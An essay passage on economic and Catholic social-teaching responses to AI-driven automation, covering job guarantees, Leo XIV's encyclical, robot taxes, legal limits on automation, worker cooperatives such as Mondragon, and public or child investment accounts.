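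On 1 July 2026 the VB-G RAM G Act replaced MGNREGA and raised the guarantee to 125 days of work. Spending used to rise with demand for work, but the national government now sets a ceiling for each state in advance, and the state must pay for anything beyond it, according to the People's Archive of Rural India's *Viksit Bharat-Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)*. Most states must also pay 40% of the cost, whereas the national government used to pay the whole wage bill, as The News Minute's *What changes as VB-G RAM G replaces MGNREGA* explains.

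The ceiling weakens the guarantee. Suppose a drought ruins the harvest in a poor state and twice as many families as usual ask for work. The state would have to pay for the additional jobs when it could least afford them, giving its officials a strong incentive to turn people away. The 60-day pause during sowing and harvest is meant to keep labour available to farmers, but it also removes the labourers' alternative to farm work in the weeks when they could otherwise bargain for higher pay because farmers need them most.

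A coalition of rural workers' groups asked the government to stop the change, complaining of unpaid wages and a facial-recognition attendance system that excluded some workers (Nitnaware, 2026, *Rural workers’ groups demand halt to VB-GRAMG Act rollout*). The government calls the transition seamless. Its figures show that more than 28 million people from about 22 million households had received work by October 2026 (Prokerala, 2026, *10.88 crore active workers registered under 'VB-G RAM G' scheme*). It's too early to know whether the average household will get more days of work than before. Two decades of experience suggest that a legal right to work is worth little without a budget that grows with demand and officials who pay on time.

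### A guarantee under mass automation

A guarantee would suit a hard transition, which is mostly what its advocates designed it for. A translator who lost her job to software could spend two years teaching refugees the language while she looked for another job. She would keep her routine and have a recent employer to vouch for her. If ordinary jobs came back, the programme would shrink.

In a lasting shortage of jobs, a job guarantee would have to continue indefinitely. Suppose 20 million Americans accepted full-time posts at Tcherneva's $15 an hour. Their wages would come to about $620 billion a year, before any spending on benefits, tools and supervisors. That is about a fifth of the gross cost of paying every adult $1,000 a month, though people with guaranteed jobs would each get much more than that. The harder problem would be finding useful work for 20 million people and enough competent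 managers to organise it.

If most paid work ended, 150 million people might want a guaranteed job. Wages alone would cost about $4.7 trillion, and the state would fund most of the country's jobs. John Paul II's 1991 warning would then apply, because a government that could reassign or dismiss most workers would have great power over them even if private owners kept the machines. Local councils, parishes and charities could be the employers, which would spread that power, but they would all depend on the state for money.

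### Work that a machine could do better

In a story often told about the economist Milton Friedman, he visited a canal site where workers were digging with shovels instead of machines. An official explained that it was a jobs programme, and Friedman asked why they didn't use spoons. The story may be invented, but it illustrates the main objection to guaranteed jobs, which is that many of them would be make-work, tasks that exist only to keep people busy. Mass automation would make the objection more serious, since everyone would know that a machine could do almost any task better than the person assigned to it.

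John Paul II's principle that work is for man counts against inventing tasks like digging a canal with a spoon, even though his emphasis on the person who works might seem to dignify them. If the popes are defending contribution, the digger can also object that he is delaying the canal, so other people would be better off if he stayed at home.

That suggests testing any guaranteed job by asking whether anyone would be worse off if the worker stayed at home. A job can pass this test even if a machine exists that could do it better. The gardeners in Gramatneusiedl passed as long as the municipality would otherwise have left its gardens untended, even if an expensive robot could have done the work. But if a robot came to cost less than supervising the gardeners, the same job would become make-work.

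Automation would probably leave more need for people in care than in gardening. A machine might remind an old man to take his tablets more reliably than a visitor could, and lift him more safely, but he may also want the company of somebody who could have been elsewhere, which the machine doesn't provide. This is a reason to create care jobs, but not to give them to everyone who applies. Some people are impatient or dishonest, and a frail person should not have to put up with them so that they can feel useful. A guarantee can promise everyone some job, but the organisers must be free to turn people down for a particular one.

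Teaching is a more mixed case. An AI tutor may well explain fractions better than someone in a guaranteed job with a few weeks' training, and do so at any hour. But a child might work harder for an adult who sees her regularly, and that adult might notice that she has stopped eating lunch. The useful job would then be to encourage and look after children while software did much of the explaining. If a school instead paid someone to repeat the software's explanations less clearly, it would be giving children worse teaching in order to employ him.

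The case for guaranteed jobs in local improvement depends on how much people care about doing the work themselves. People value amateur choirs even though recordings sound better. Residents who restore their own museum may similarly value having done it, and they may know which objects matter to the town. Few people feel that way about filling potholes, and most would rather have a machine do it quickly.

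Advocates of a guarantee argue that useful work can go undone because employers respond to what customers can pay for, and many people who need care or company have little money. This is a good reply to the claim that useful work would already exist as ordinary jobs. The American bishops made this point in 1986, when they noted both the country's unemployment and its unmet needs. Mass automation would leave many of those needs in place and free more people to meet them.

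The choir raises another difficulty, though, because its members sing unpaid. If people with a basic income would visit the elderly and restore museums anyway, a government hardly needs to employ them. The best answer is that a job guarantee would help people who know few others in a way that money alone does not. A retired teacher with many friends will soon hear of a child who needs help with reading, but a man of fifty who has lived alone since his divorce may not, and after hundreds of rejected applications he may not go looking. Under a guarantee, an organiser would find the child, introduce them and expect him to turn up.

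A basic income could also help to keep guaranteed jobs from becoming pointless. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity recommends both policies, with basic income as a general floor and guaranteed jobs mainly for people who lack structure, company and recognition. If people could live without a guaranteed job, organisers would struggle to fill pointless ones. If the guarantee replaced all other support, people would have to accept even pointless work, so filling the jobs would not show that they were worth doing.

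Even good jobs would still be at risk of replacement by cheaper machines. A school that employed twenty adults to sit with struggling readers could face pressure to buy software instead, especially if the adults' wages came out of its own budget. A government that wanted people to keep doing this work might have to pay for it separately or limit which tasks the school could automate.

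## Limits on automation

Some Catholics, trade unionists and economists want governments to limit automation as well as help the people it harms. A government could slow automation by taxing machines or by making firms retrain their staff before replacing them. It could also steer research towards tools that help nurses rather than replace them. Hardly anyone in this debate wants a general ban. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV asks for rigorous evaluation of AI and "at times, a slower pace" in adopting it, and says this does not mean opposing progress.

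### What Leo XIV rules out

In paragraph 152, Leo XIV writes that protecting employment opportunities "must remain the general rule" and that the pursuit of greater profits "cannot justify choices that systematically sacrifice jobs". His reason is that a human being is an end and not a means.

Leo clearly rules out a standing policy, in a company that is already profitable, of replacing people wherever software is cheaper. But his rule is a general one, so it has exceptions, and it concerns systematic cuts made in pursuit of *greater* profits. A firm that cuts jobs once, in one department, is not doing it systematically, and a firm that would otherwise close is not pursuing greater profits. He leaves room for a machine that takes over welding inside toxic tanks, or one that saves a factory from bankruptcy. The rule also concerns employment opportunities, which are not the same as existing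 jobs, so a bank could close its cheque-processing office if it opened as many posts elsewhere that the same people could fill.

An industry can lose most of its jobs even if every employer follows the rule in paragraph 152. Suppose forty insurers each replace a tenth of their remaining clerks every year, because the others are doing so and any insurer that held back would lose its customers. None of them is seeking greater profits, yet after ten years about two-thirds of the jobs are gone. The rule makes more sense when applied to whoever sets the terms on which the insurers compete than to individual employers. John Paul II gave that role to the indirect employer.

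### What a firm would have to show

Leo XIV comes closer to a policy in paragraph 156. He writes that "every introduction of automation and AI" should come with verifiable measures to protect workers' employment, retraining and participation, and that it is not enough to react when jobs disappear. He calls such criteria "one viable path", so a Catholic who shares his aim may prefer a different one. The Dublin labour lawyer Mark Bell, in *Dignity of Work*, likewise thinks the encyclical identifies principles and leaves the detailed law to others.

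Paragraph 156 gives workers no veto and sets no minimum number of jobs. Its most demanding word is "verifiable", because nobody can verify an employer's promise to value its people. Leo does not list the evidence he has in mind, but it is not hard to work out for a particular firm, such as an insurer with 200 claims clerks that buys an AI system able to assess most claims.

| Leo XIV's condition | Evidence an outsider could check | What would not be enough |
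| --- | --- | --- |
| Employment | How many of the 200 have a job a year later, there or elsewhere, and at what pay | A statement that AI "augments" the staff |
| Retraining | Paid hours of training, and how many clerks got the posts they trained for | A link to an online course |
| Participation | Records that clerks saw the plan before the purchase, and of what changed as a result | A meeting after managers had signed the contract |

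The insurer could end up with 120 clerks and still meet these conditions. It could eliminate the other 80 jobs without dismissing anyone if 30 clerks retired on a full pension and 50 moved to work of similar pay.

A workable law would need a threshold, since "every introduction" would cover even a spelling checker. More seriously, the conditions protect people who already have jobs, whereas young Americans in exposed occupations have lost out mainly because employers are hiring less. The insurer could keep all 200 clerks, retrain them well and never hire another beginner. That would satisfy most readings of paragraph 156 but defeat the purpose of paragraph 152, so a firm should also have to show how its hiring has changed.

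*What the Pope got wrong*, an article on the news site Transformer, argues that retraining suits small-scale unemployment but is useless against job losses on the scale that AI companies hope for. This is right if the shortage of jobs is lasting, because retrained clerks would compete for too few posts. But retraining is only one of Leo's three conditions, and he also wants taxation and social protection to correct concentrations of wealth. The article's stronger criticism is that he gives no specifics.

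### Unions, companies and a hostile think tank

Union leaders welcomed the encyclical. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, said on the day of publication that the pope was asking for the same guardrails as the labour movement, according to People's World's *AFL-CIO praises Pope Leo's denunciation of AI's danger*. In September she said the encyclical could have been "written by the trade union movement", as O'Connell (2026) reported in *AFL-CIO president*. The *Unions and Magnifica Humanitas Reference Guide*, from the North Shore AFL-CIO in Ohio, goes through the text in detail and uses paragraph 156 to urge unions to act before jobs disappear. In the Philippines, the labour research group EILER cited the encyclical in asking for stronger protections (Sunday Examiner's *Labour groups cite Magnifica Humanitas in call for Philippine worker protections* (2026)).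 Unions have an interest here because a rule that workers must take part in decisions gives unions a role.

Reactions from business have been more mixed. McLellan's *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical* reports that Gates, who proposed a robot tax in 2017, endorsed the encyclical. According to Famiglia Cristiana's *Leone XIV e l'intelligenza artificiale*, the entrepreneurs, lawyers and trade unionists who discussed it in an Italian labour-law journal took it as an appeal to govern AI, not an attack on it. A general endorsement commits an executive to little, and none of these reports mentions a company that has agreed to meet the conditions in paragraph 156.

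The most detailed attack came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours rapid innovation. ITIF's *The Pope’s AI Encyclical Marks the Triumph of Social Capitalism Over Neoliberalism* (2026) asks whether it was inhumane to develop the tractor, or the telephone switch that replaced operators. It argues that if AI must protect employment, productivity growth will be slow by definition.

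### Acemoglu's complaint

In *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI*, the MIT economist and Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu (2026) welcomes the encyclical but says Leo stopped short of the most consequential question, what AI should be designed to do. The industry's goal is a system that can do everything a person can. Acemoglu would rather have AI do what people cannot, so that an electrician gets help diagnosing a fault and a teacher can adapt lessons to each child. Leo does ask for systems centred on the person and not only on performance, but he never objects to the goal of building a machine that could replace anyone.

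Acemoglu argues that designing AI to imitate people is a technical mistake as well as a social one. People learn from a few examples and by trial and error in the world, while AI models find patterns in enormous amounts of data and, he writes, "have yet to demonstrate genuine creativity". Because they are so different, he thinks, people and AI produce more as partners than when AI imitates people.

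The mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence against the remark about creativity. An AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in July 2026, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a central problem in the theory of computation since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. A definition of genuine creativity that excludes these results would not help an employer decide whom to hire.

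Without that premise, Acemoglu can no longer say that replacing people is generally inefficient, because sometimes it will be the cheapest way to get good work done. A nurse who consults an AI system about symptoms is also teaching her hospital to trust the system without her, so the tool may eventually replace her.

Much of Acemoglu's case still holds. Companies and governments choose which tools to fund, and the choice seems to affect who has work, since employment among young workers in the Stanford payroll study fell mainly where people use AI to automate tasks. Acemoglu also doubts that governments will compensate the losers. He says four decades of digital automation concentrated the gains at the top, and that for billions of people in poor countries a decent job is the only reliable way out of poverty. These arguments concern fairness and power, and they hold however capable the machines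 become. But they require accepting some lost output for the sake of other goals. Acemoglu hoped to avoid this trade-off, which Leo XIV can defend more easily because he thinks work is good for the person doing it.

Arab News' reprint of the article, *World must carefully consider AI's purpose*, also keeps the remedies. It ends with a list that includes antitrust action, public investment in AI that complements people, and rights for workers over their data. Thomas Kochan, a specialist in employment relations at MIT, would start inside the firm. In *Heeding the pope's call to ensure AI protects human dignity*, he urges employers to work with their staff on ways to add to workers' skills.

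### A tax system that favours machines

One argument for restraining automation needs no Catholic premises. Most governments tax wages more heavily than equipment, so a firm can save money by installing a machine that wastes resources. For example, a worker who earns 50,000 a year costs the firm 62,500 if the taxes on his labour are 25%. A machine that does the same work for 58,000 a year costs the firm 60,900 if the tax on it is 5%. The firm saves 1,600 a year by choosing the machine, even though the machine costs 8,000 more before tax.

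| | Worker | Machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost before tax | 50,000 | 58,000 |
| Tax | 12,500 | 2,900 |
| Cost to the firm | 62,500 | 60,900 |

The firm saves 1,600 by automating, but the machine uses 8,000 more in resources than the worker did, and the government loses 9,600 in tax. In effect, taxpayers fund both the firm's saving and the wasted resources. If both tax rates were 15%, the worker would cost 57,500 and the machine 66,700, so the firm would keep the worker.

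The wage in this calculation represents the value of what the worker could produce elsewhere. If he would be unemployed instead, the economy also loses that production, and automating is even more wasteful.

Although these rates are invented, the imbalance they illustrate is real. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017, later revised) put the effective American tax rate on robots after the 2017 tax reform at 1.8%. Since 2025, American firms have again been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. According to *Automation and Taxation* (2021), Acemoglu and his co-authors argued in 2020 that the American tax system is biased towards capital and pushes the labour share too low in jobs on the margin of automation.

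Some economists use "robot tax" to mean only the removal of this bias. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI, defines it that way and lists several methods already proposed. A government could raise corporation tax, refuse deductions for investment in automation, or charge firms whose automation leads to layoffs. It could also cut payroll taxes, which would avoid having to define a robot.

Equal treatment would not protect many jobs for long. In the example, it changes the firm's decision only while the machine costs between 50,000 and about 59,500 before tax. If machines get 10% cheaper every year, the price falls through that range in less than two years, and after that the firm automates under any neutral tax. The bias wastes resources, so ending it is still worthwhile. But a government that wants to keep people in work when the machine really is cheaper has to tax machines more heavily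 than labour, and it needs a different justification for doing so.

### How large a robot tax economists support

Economists usually advise governments to let firms produce as cheaply as they can, then tax those who gain and redistribute the money, because taxing the machines firms use to make other things reduces total output. Rebelo and his co-authors looked for exceptions to this rule.

In one economic model, people do either routine work, which robots can replace, or non-routine work, which robots make more productive. The government wants to help routine workers, but it can see only what people earn, not what kind of work they do. If it is very generous to people with low earnings, some well-paid non-routine workers, such as programmers, will cut their hours to qualify for the same support. A robot tax narrows the gap between the two groups' wages before income tax, which makes cutting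 hours less attractive and lets the government be more generous.

The best tax in this model is small and temporary. Rebelo and colleagues put it at 5.1% in the decade beginning in 2018, 2.2% in the next, 0.6% in the third and zero after that. The tax declines because the model assumes that people choose an occupation before they start work and can never change it. The tax helps older routine workers until they retire, but keeping it longer would encourage young people to train for routine jobs such as cashier. The model also doesn't support Gates's argument that robot taxes should replace lost taxes on wages, because automation in the model raises output and total tax revenue.

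Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, reached a similar result with fewer assumptions about how robots and workers combine. They too assume that markets are competitive and that the tax system cannot distinguish between people with the same income. The right tax then depends on how much robots change wages at different points in the income distribution, which other economists had estimated for American industrial robots between 1990 and 2007. According to Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, the published version supports a tax of between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. The range in a draft from April of that year was 3.78% to 6.42%, so the exact figure is unreliable, but neither range is high. Costinot and Werning also found that the right tax may fall as automation spreads, because each additional robot has less effect on wages. They conclude that technological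 progress is always welcome, even when governments have only imperfect taxes.

Taxes of this size would save few jobs. In the example above, a 5.1% tax on the machine would raise its cost to 60,958, and the firm would still replace the worker.

These results may not carry over to mass automation. The evidence on wages comes from factory robots, and Rebelo's model assumes that young people can avoid the harm by training for non-routine work. Young Americans entering office occupations that AI can automate seem to have done so and found fewer jobs. If training no longer protects them, there is less reason for the tax to end when today's older workers retire. However, an earlier version of the model supports a robot tax only while automation is partial, because once machines do all the routine work, there are no routine wages left for the tax to raise.

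Both models also leave out the good that work does for the worker, which the popes care about most. People in the models value income and dislike working, so someone who loses a job and receives full compensation is no worse off. A Catholic economist could accept the mathematics and still want a higher tax, though nobody has worked out how much higher, because automation that removes a person's chance to contribute would do harm that no firm bears.

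### The case for a larger tax

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) defend a much heavier tax without giving any special weight to workers. They argue that a firm that replaces its staff keeps the whole saving, but the former staff spend less, and other firms bear most of the lost sales.

In an example based on their illustrative values, ten firms share a market equally and pay each worker 50,000. AI can do a worker's tasks for 15,000, which saves the firm 35,000. The displaced worker recovers 30% of his income from a new job or benefits, so he is 35,000 poorer, and he would have spent half of that on the ten firms' products. The industry therefore loses 17,500 in sales, of which the firm that replaced him bears only 1,750 and its nine rivals bear 15,750.

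Each additional task costs a firm more to automate. A firm acting alone will keep automating until the next task costs 33,250 to convert (the 35,000 saving less its own lost sales). If the ten owners decided together, considering only their own profit, they would stop at 17,500. Competition therefore produces almost twice as much automation as the owners would want. A tax of 15,750 on each automated task would make every firm face the full loss and stop at 17,500.

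As with the forty insurers, each firm does best by automating, no matter what the others do. A voluntary agreement would therefore not hold, and appealing to employers' consciences would not work either. Nor would a basic income change a firm's decision, because it does not affect what the firm gains by automating one more task.

The mechanism is plausible, but its size is uncertain. In the basic model, owners spend none of their extra profits on the industry's products. The distortion remains when the paper later relaxes this assumption, but money that leaves one industry may still be spent in another, and central banks can counter a general fall in spending. The effect also disappears if displaced workers soon earn as much as before. With American unemployment at 4%, there is no sign yet of a collapse in demand. The argument would matter far more if jobs remained scarce than if the transition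 were quick.

### Limits already in force

Governments and unions already restrict automation in various ways, though seldom under that name.

Dismissal law mostly makes replacing people slower and more expensive. French law accepts technological change as a ground for dismissal, but the employer must first try to find the worker another post. Spanish employers owe 20 days' pay for each year of service, up to a year's pay. In the United States, large employers generally have to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, and since March 2025 New York has asked them to say whether automation was a cause. A Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would make companies report layoffs due to AI.

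China has gone further in at least one case. In December 2025 the Beijing labour authorities publicised an arbitration ruling about a man who collected map data until his employer switched to AI. The arbitrators held that adopting AI was the company's own business decision, not the kind of unforeseeable change that lets an employer end a contract. Little in existing law comes closer to Leo XIV's rule that profit cannot justify sacrificing jobs.

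Strict rules like these can backfire. *Babel Without Jerusalem*, a critical essay on the encyclical, warns that employment degrades when people protect it without understanding what produces it. An employer who cannot dismiss a clerk when software improves may decide not to hire one, which would hurt beginners first.

Works councils, the elected staff bodies common in continental Europe, come close to what Leo means by participation. German employers must consult theirs before introducing AI. In German companies with more than 20 employees, the council can insist on a plan to compensate staff who lose out from a major change to the company's methods, but it cannot stop the change. French councils can delay such changes. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend new AI tools because it had begun using them before its council had given its opinion.

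Some American unions have won stronger terms through bargaining. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts ratified a contract in February 2025 that bars fully automated port equipment until 2030 and protects jobs when ports use partly automated equipment. Since 2023, hotel and casino workers in Las Vegas have been entitled to notice and severance pay if new technology eliminates their jobs. Shuler has argued that such contracts protect workers from AI, according to People's World's *AFL-CIO's Shuler*. But only about a tenth of American employees belong to a union. The dockworkers' ban also raises costs for importers and their customers, and it goes well beyond paragraph 156 because it forbids full automation however much a port retrains its workers.

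Other rules require a person to do the work. New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI systems from providing therapy and barred community colleges from using AI in place of a course's instructor. California's legislature voted in 2023 and 2024 to require human operators in heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both bills. The Illinois rules are easier to defend than New Jersey's, because petrol is the same whoever pumps it, but a patient or student may need a person's attention and responsibility.

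Robot taxes are rare. South Korea's, often called the first, was a cut in a tax credit for investment in automation. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of the field, cites an evaluation suggesting that the cut may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs. Dizikes notes that European Union policymakers considered a robot tax but did not enact one. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed one for the United States in October 2025. The review also reports doubts about whether such a tax can be defined or administered. Spreadsheets also replace clerks, so it is unclear which technologies to tax, and companies might avoid the tax by renting AI from abroad. *Position* recommends taxing tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, because providers already count them. A token tax would be easier to audit, but the rate would be the same whether a teacher used AI to prepare lessons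 or a firm used it to replace teachers.

### Lost output, foreign rivals and drudgery

ITIF is right that limits on automation become very expensive if they last. If a machine costs 30,000 a year and a worker 50,000, keeping the worker wastes 20,000 a year. If he is 62 and retires at 65, the total is 60,000, which many people would think a fair price for keeping him in work. If he is 30, the total by 65 is 700,000, and more if the machine gets cheaper. A country that had protected every job this way would still employ lift operators. This favours protecting people during a transition, as the declining tax in Rebelo's model would, over protecting jobs permanently.

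Leo XIV asks for measures to protect workers' employment, which a good job elsewhere could satisfy. ITIF attacks a stronger claim than he makes, reading him as wanting governments to ensure that nobody ever loses a job to AI. ITIF also wants better training and a "world-class" system for helping displaced workers, so the two sides disagree less about retraining than about whether firms should have to arrange it before automating.

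ITIF also objects that the West is competing with China over AI and that the Chinese Communist Party will never slow down. This argument concerns the development of AI and has less force against conditions on its use. A rule requiring insurers to consult their clerks would do little to slow research on new models, although it might reduce sales of existing ones. The Beijing ruling suggests that China's authorities see no contradiction between promoting AI and restricting dismissals.

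The commercial version of the objection is more troublesome. If Spain made its call centres keep their staff, customers could take their contracts to a country that did not, and the Spanish workers would lose their jobs anyway. A port, a school or a hospital ward cannot move abroad, so governments have more freedom to protect jobs there. For work that can move, they would need common rules, and in paragraph 155 Leo asks for protections at the international level. Such rules are hard to agree on, and a poor country that hopes to attract the call centres has little reason to sign.

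ITIF's example of drudgery is refuse collection. A self-driving truck would relieve people of backbreaking work, and ITIF expects the collectors to find safer jobs. Catholic teaching gives no reason to preserve bin lifting for its own sake, since it holds that work exists to serve people. But ITIF's prediction about the collectors' next jobs is doubtful. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) found that experienced Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs in the 1980s were still earning about 25% less several years later than they otherwise would have.

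A practical reason to consult the collectors is that they know better than ITIF or the pope whether they want to be relieved of the work. A man of fifty with a bad back may gladly give up his round for a pension or a job in the depot. If the truck saves the town 30,000 a year, the town can afford to offer him either. But if a private contractor owns the truck, the saving goes to the contractor, and the collector has no claim on it unless a law or a union contract gives him one.

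## Wider ownership of the machines

If the refuse collectors owned the self-driving truck, they would keep the 30,000 a year it saves. Supporters of wider ownership argue from cases like this that if machines move income from workers to owners, more people should be owners. In paragraph 160 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV discusses income from capital displacing income from labour. Since 1891, popes have wanted more people to own capital, but they expected workers to buy it out of their wages.

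### Property bought with wages

Leo XIII wrote in paragraph 46 of *Rerum Novarum* that the law should encourage "as many as possible of the people" to become owners. He expected this to divide property more evenly, make people work harder because the land was theirs, and give them a reason not to emigrate. He had in mind a labourer who saves part of a decent wage and buys a field, which he described in paragraph 5 as only the man's wages in another form.

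Pius XI repeated the advice that workers save and become owners in *Quadragesimo Anno*, and asked in paragraph 63 how a man who has nothing but his work could save anything except out of his pay. He meant this as an argument for higher wages. Under mass automation it becomes an objection to the plan, because people without wages can't save to buy a stake. They would have to inherit one or be given one. Pius also wrote in paragraph 61 that workers should not work less because they have become wealthier, since man is born to work as a bird is born to fly.

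In paragraph 65 of *Quadragesimo Anno*, Pius XI recommended adding elements of partnership to the wage contract, so that workers share in ownership, management or profits. This was advice rather than a requirement, because he had denied in the previous paragraph that hiring people for wages is unjust in itself. John XXIII went somewhat further in *Mater et Magistra*, saying he wanted workers to acquire shares in their companies over time.

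In *Centesimus Annus* (1991), John Paul II added that know-how and skill had become a form of property no less important than land. Most people in rich countries have no other productive property. A translator who studied for five years used to own a skill that would earn her a living for forty. Cheap translation software destroys most of that skill's value, and nobody owes her compensation.

### Belloc and Chesterton

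Two English Catholic writers, Hilaire Belloc and G. K. Chesterton, made wide ownership into a political programme called distributism. In *The Servile State* (1912), Belloc argued that capitalism was unstable because most people had political freedom but owned nothing. He expected it to settle into a system in which the law compelled people without property to work for the owners in return for security. His remedy was a country of small farms, shops and workshops. In *The Restoration of Property* (1936), he proposed heavier taxes on chain stores and other large businesses to protect small ones. Chesterton accepted that some machines were too big to divide, and thought their workers could own them jointly.

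Belloc's forecast only partly fits mass automation. The owners of an automated factory would have no use for forced labour, so people without property might get their security without working for it. But they would also have nothing to withhold if the owners or the government decided to give them less.

The usual objection to distributism is that small producers have higher costs. AI may narrow the gap, since a carpenter can now use software for her accounts, advertising and drawings, but a furniture factory can use the same software and also has robots.

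### Joint ownership and the claim on data

John Paul II gave the fullest account of ownership in section 14 of *Laborem Exercens*. He wrote that the only legitimate title to the means of production, private or public, is that they serve labour. He commended proposals for joint ownership, profit-sharing and shareholding by workers, and he allowed public ownership of some means of production in suitable conditions. But he argued that a government does not socialise a factory merely by taking it from its owners, because another small group then runs it. For him, property is truly social only if each person can consider himself, "on the basis of his work", a part-owner of the "great workbench" at which everyone works.

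That phrase is a problem for someone who has no work. They could instead appeal to John Paul II's point that capital embodies the work of earlier generations. Senator Bernie Sanders makes a secular version of this argument in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, where he says AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge. Leo XIV treats data as a common good in paragraph 108 of his encyclical, which suggests a similar argument.

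The argument supports a public claim to some share of AI's profits, but it does not determine how large that share should be. Engineers and investors contributed too, and Pius XI wrote in paragraph 53 that neither capital nor labour may claim the whole of what they produce together. The argument also applies to people outside America, whom Sanders's fund would not pay. A teacher in Nairobi whose lessons helped to train a model has as good a claim as a teacher in Vermont.

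### Mondragon

The best-known attempt to put Catholic teaching on ownership into practice is Mondragon, a federation of worker cooperatives in the Basque Country of northern Spain. José María Arizmendiarrieta, a young priest, arrived in the town of Mondragón in 1941 and opened a technical school two years later. In 1956, five of its graduates founded the first industrial cooperative, which made paraffin heaters. The federation now has about 70,000 workers in some 80 cooperatives, and annual sales of around €11 billion. The cooperatives include supermarkets and a bank, and several make machine tools and equipment for automating factories.

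A new member typically pays in about €15,000, often in instalments, and gets one vote in the assembly that elects the board. The cooperative credits part of each year's profit to an account in her name, and she can normally withdraw the money only when she leaves or retires. Top managers usually earn at most about six times as much as the lowest-paid members, while the chief executive of a large American company commonly earns more than 200 times as much as a typical worker.

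Mondragon's worst failure was Fagor Electrodomésticos, a household appliance maker that grew out of the original cooperative. It borrowed heavily to expand abroad, lost much of its market when Spanish housebuilding collapsed, and went bankrupt in 2013 with more than 5,000 employees. Other Mondragon cooperatives had lent it money but eventually refused to lend more. They found new jobs or early retirement for most of its Basque members, which few ordinary employers would have done. But members lost savings they had kept in the firm, and workers in its foreign factories, who were not members, had no right to a transfer. In 2022 two of the most successful cooperatives, Ulma and Orona, which together employed about 11,000 people, voted to leave the federation.

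The transfers worked because the other cooperatives had jobs for Fagor's members. If most of those cooperatives automated in the same decade, they would have far fewer jobs to offer.

### When a cooperative buys machines

Suppose a cooperative has 5 million a year left after paying for materials, which gives each of its 100 members 50,000. It could spend 1.5 million renting machines that would leave work for only ten people.

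An ordinary company would save 4.5 million in wages and spend 1.5 million, so it would automate at once. The cooperative would save nothing by replacing members it continued to pay. If all 100 stayed and shared the remaining work, each would get 35,000 for working about four hours a week instead of 50,000 for working full time. Members would disagree about whether to accept that, but the people affected would make the decision, as the popes have wanted since Pius XI.

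Competition would soon limit their choice. A company with ten employees and the machines has costs of 2 million, and similar rivals would eventually push prices down until each company had about 2 million left after paying for materials.

| | Before rivals automate | After rivals automate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 members, no machines | 50,000 each | 20,000 each |
| 100 members sharing the work left by the machines | 35,000 each | 5,000 each |
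| 10 members with the machines | 350,000 each | 50,000 each |

After prices fall, the cooperative can support ten people properly or 100 people badly. Its customers get most of the gain. If the members bought the machines instead of renting them, they would also earn a return on their investment, but they would need the money to buy them first.

Another problem appears in the bottom row, where ten remaining members would each get 350,000 before prices fall. Every new member would reduce that amount, so the existing members would have good reason to let colleagues retire and admit nobody. A cooperative that automates can therefore become a small group of rich owners without breaking any of its rules.

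Employee shares in an ordinary company have similar limits. A clerk with $20,000 in shares that yield 4% receives $800 a year. If the company replaces her, she would need $1 million in shares to make up for a $40,000 salary. In many American schemes, the company also buys back the shares of workers who leave, so she would not keep hers for long.

Employee ownership works well while workplaces need people. In a lasting job shortage, the people who most needed capital would be those without a workplace, and only a stake that does not depend on having a job would reach them.

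### Accounts and public funds

The United States has begun to give children such stakes. A 2025 law created Trump Accounts, and the Treasury puts $1,000 into the account of each child born between 2025 and 2028. Asian Journal's *Treasury creates investment accounts for 60 million more children* (2026) reports that nearly 70 million accounts existed by October 2026 and that the Treasury had set up most of them automatically. Families still have to claim them. According to the White House's *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (2026), the accounts had passed $9 billion by December. That averages about $130 per account.

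Rich donors have added to the government's money. SpaceX and Elon Musk will give two SpaceX shares to every active Trump Account (Revell, *Trump Accounts explained*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that a founder of Anthropic would soon make a large gift as well (Reuters, *Anthropic founder to make large gift to Trump accounts, Bessent says*, 2026).

Leo XIII might have liked accounts in a child's own name, since he thought property was only property if its owner could dispose of it. He would have been less happy with how the accounts divide property. At a real return of 4%, a deposit of $1,000 at birth grows to about $2,000 by age 18 and then yields $81 a year. Parents may add up to $5,000 a year, and a child whose parents always added the maximum would have about $130,000, which yields $5,200 a year. The accounts make more people owners but could widen the gap between them.

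A public fund would treat everyone equally. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. His Senate office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, expects an annual payout of 5% to give everyone in America more than $1,000. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports that 69% of survey respondents supported transferring half of the companies' stock to a public fund.

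The payout may be hard to deliver because, as Roll Call notes, the fund could not sell its stock and would have to rely on company dividends. Sanders concedes that many AI firms are not yet profitable, and a company that loses money or reinvests all its profits pays no dividend, however valuable its stock. The tax would also fall on existing shareholders, including pension funds.

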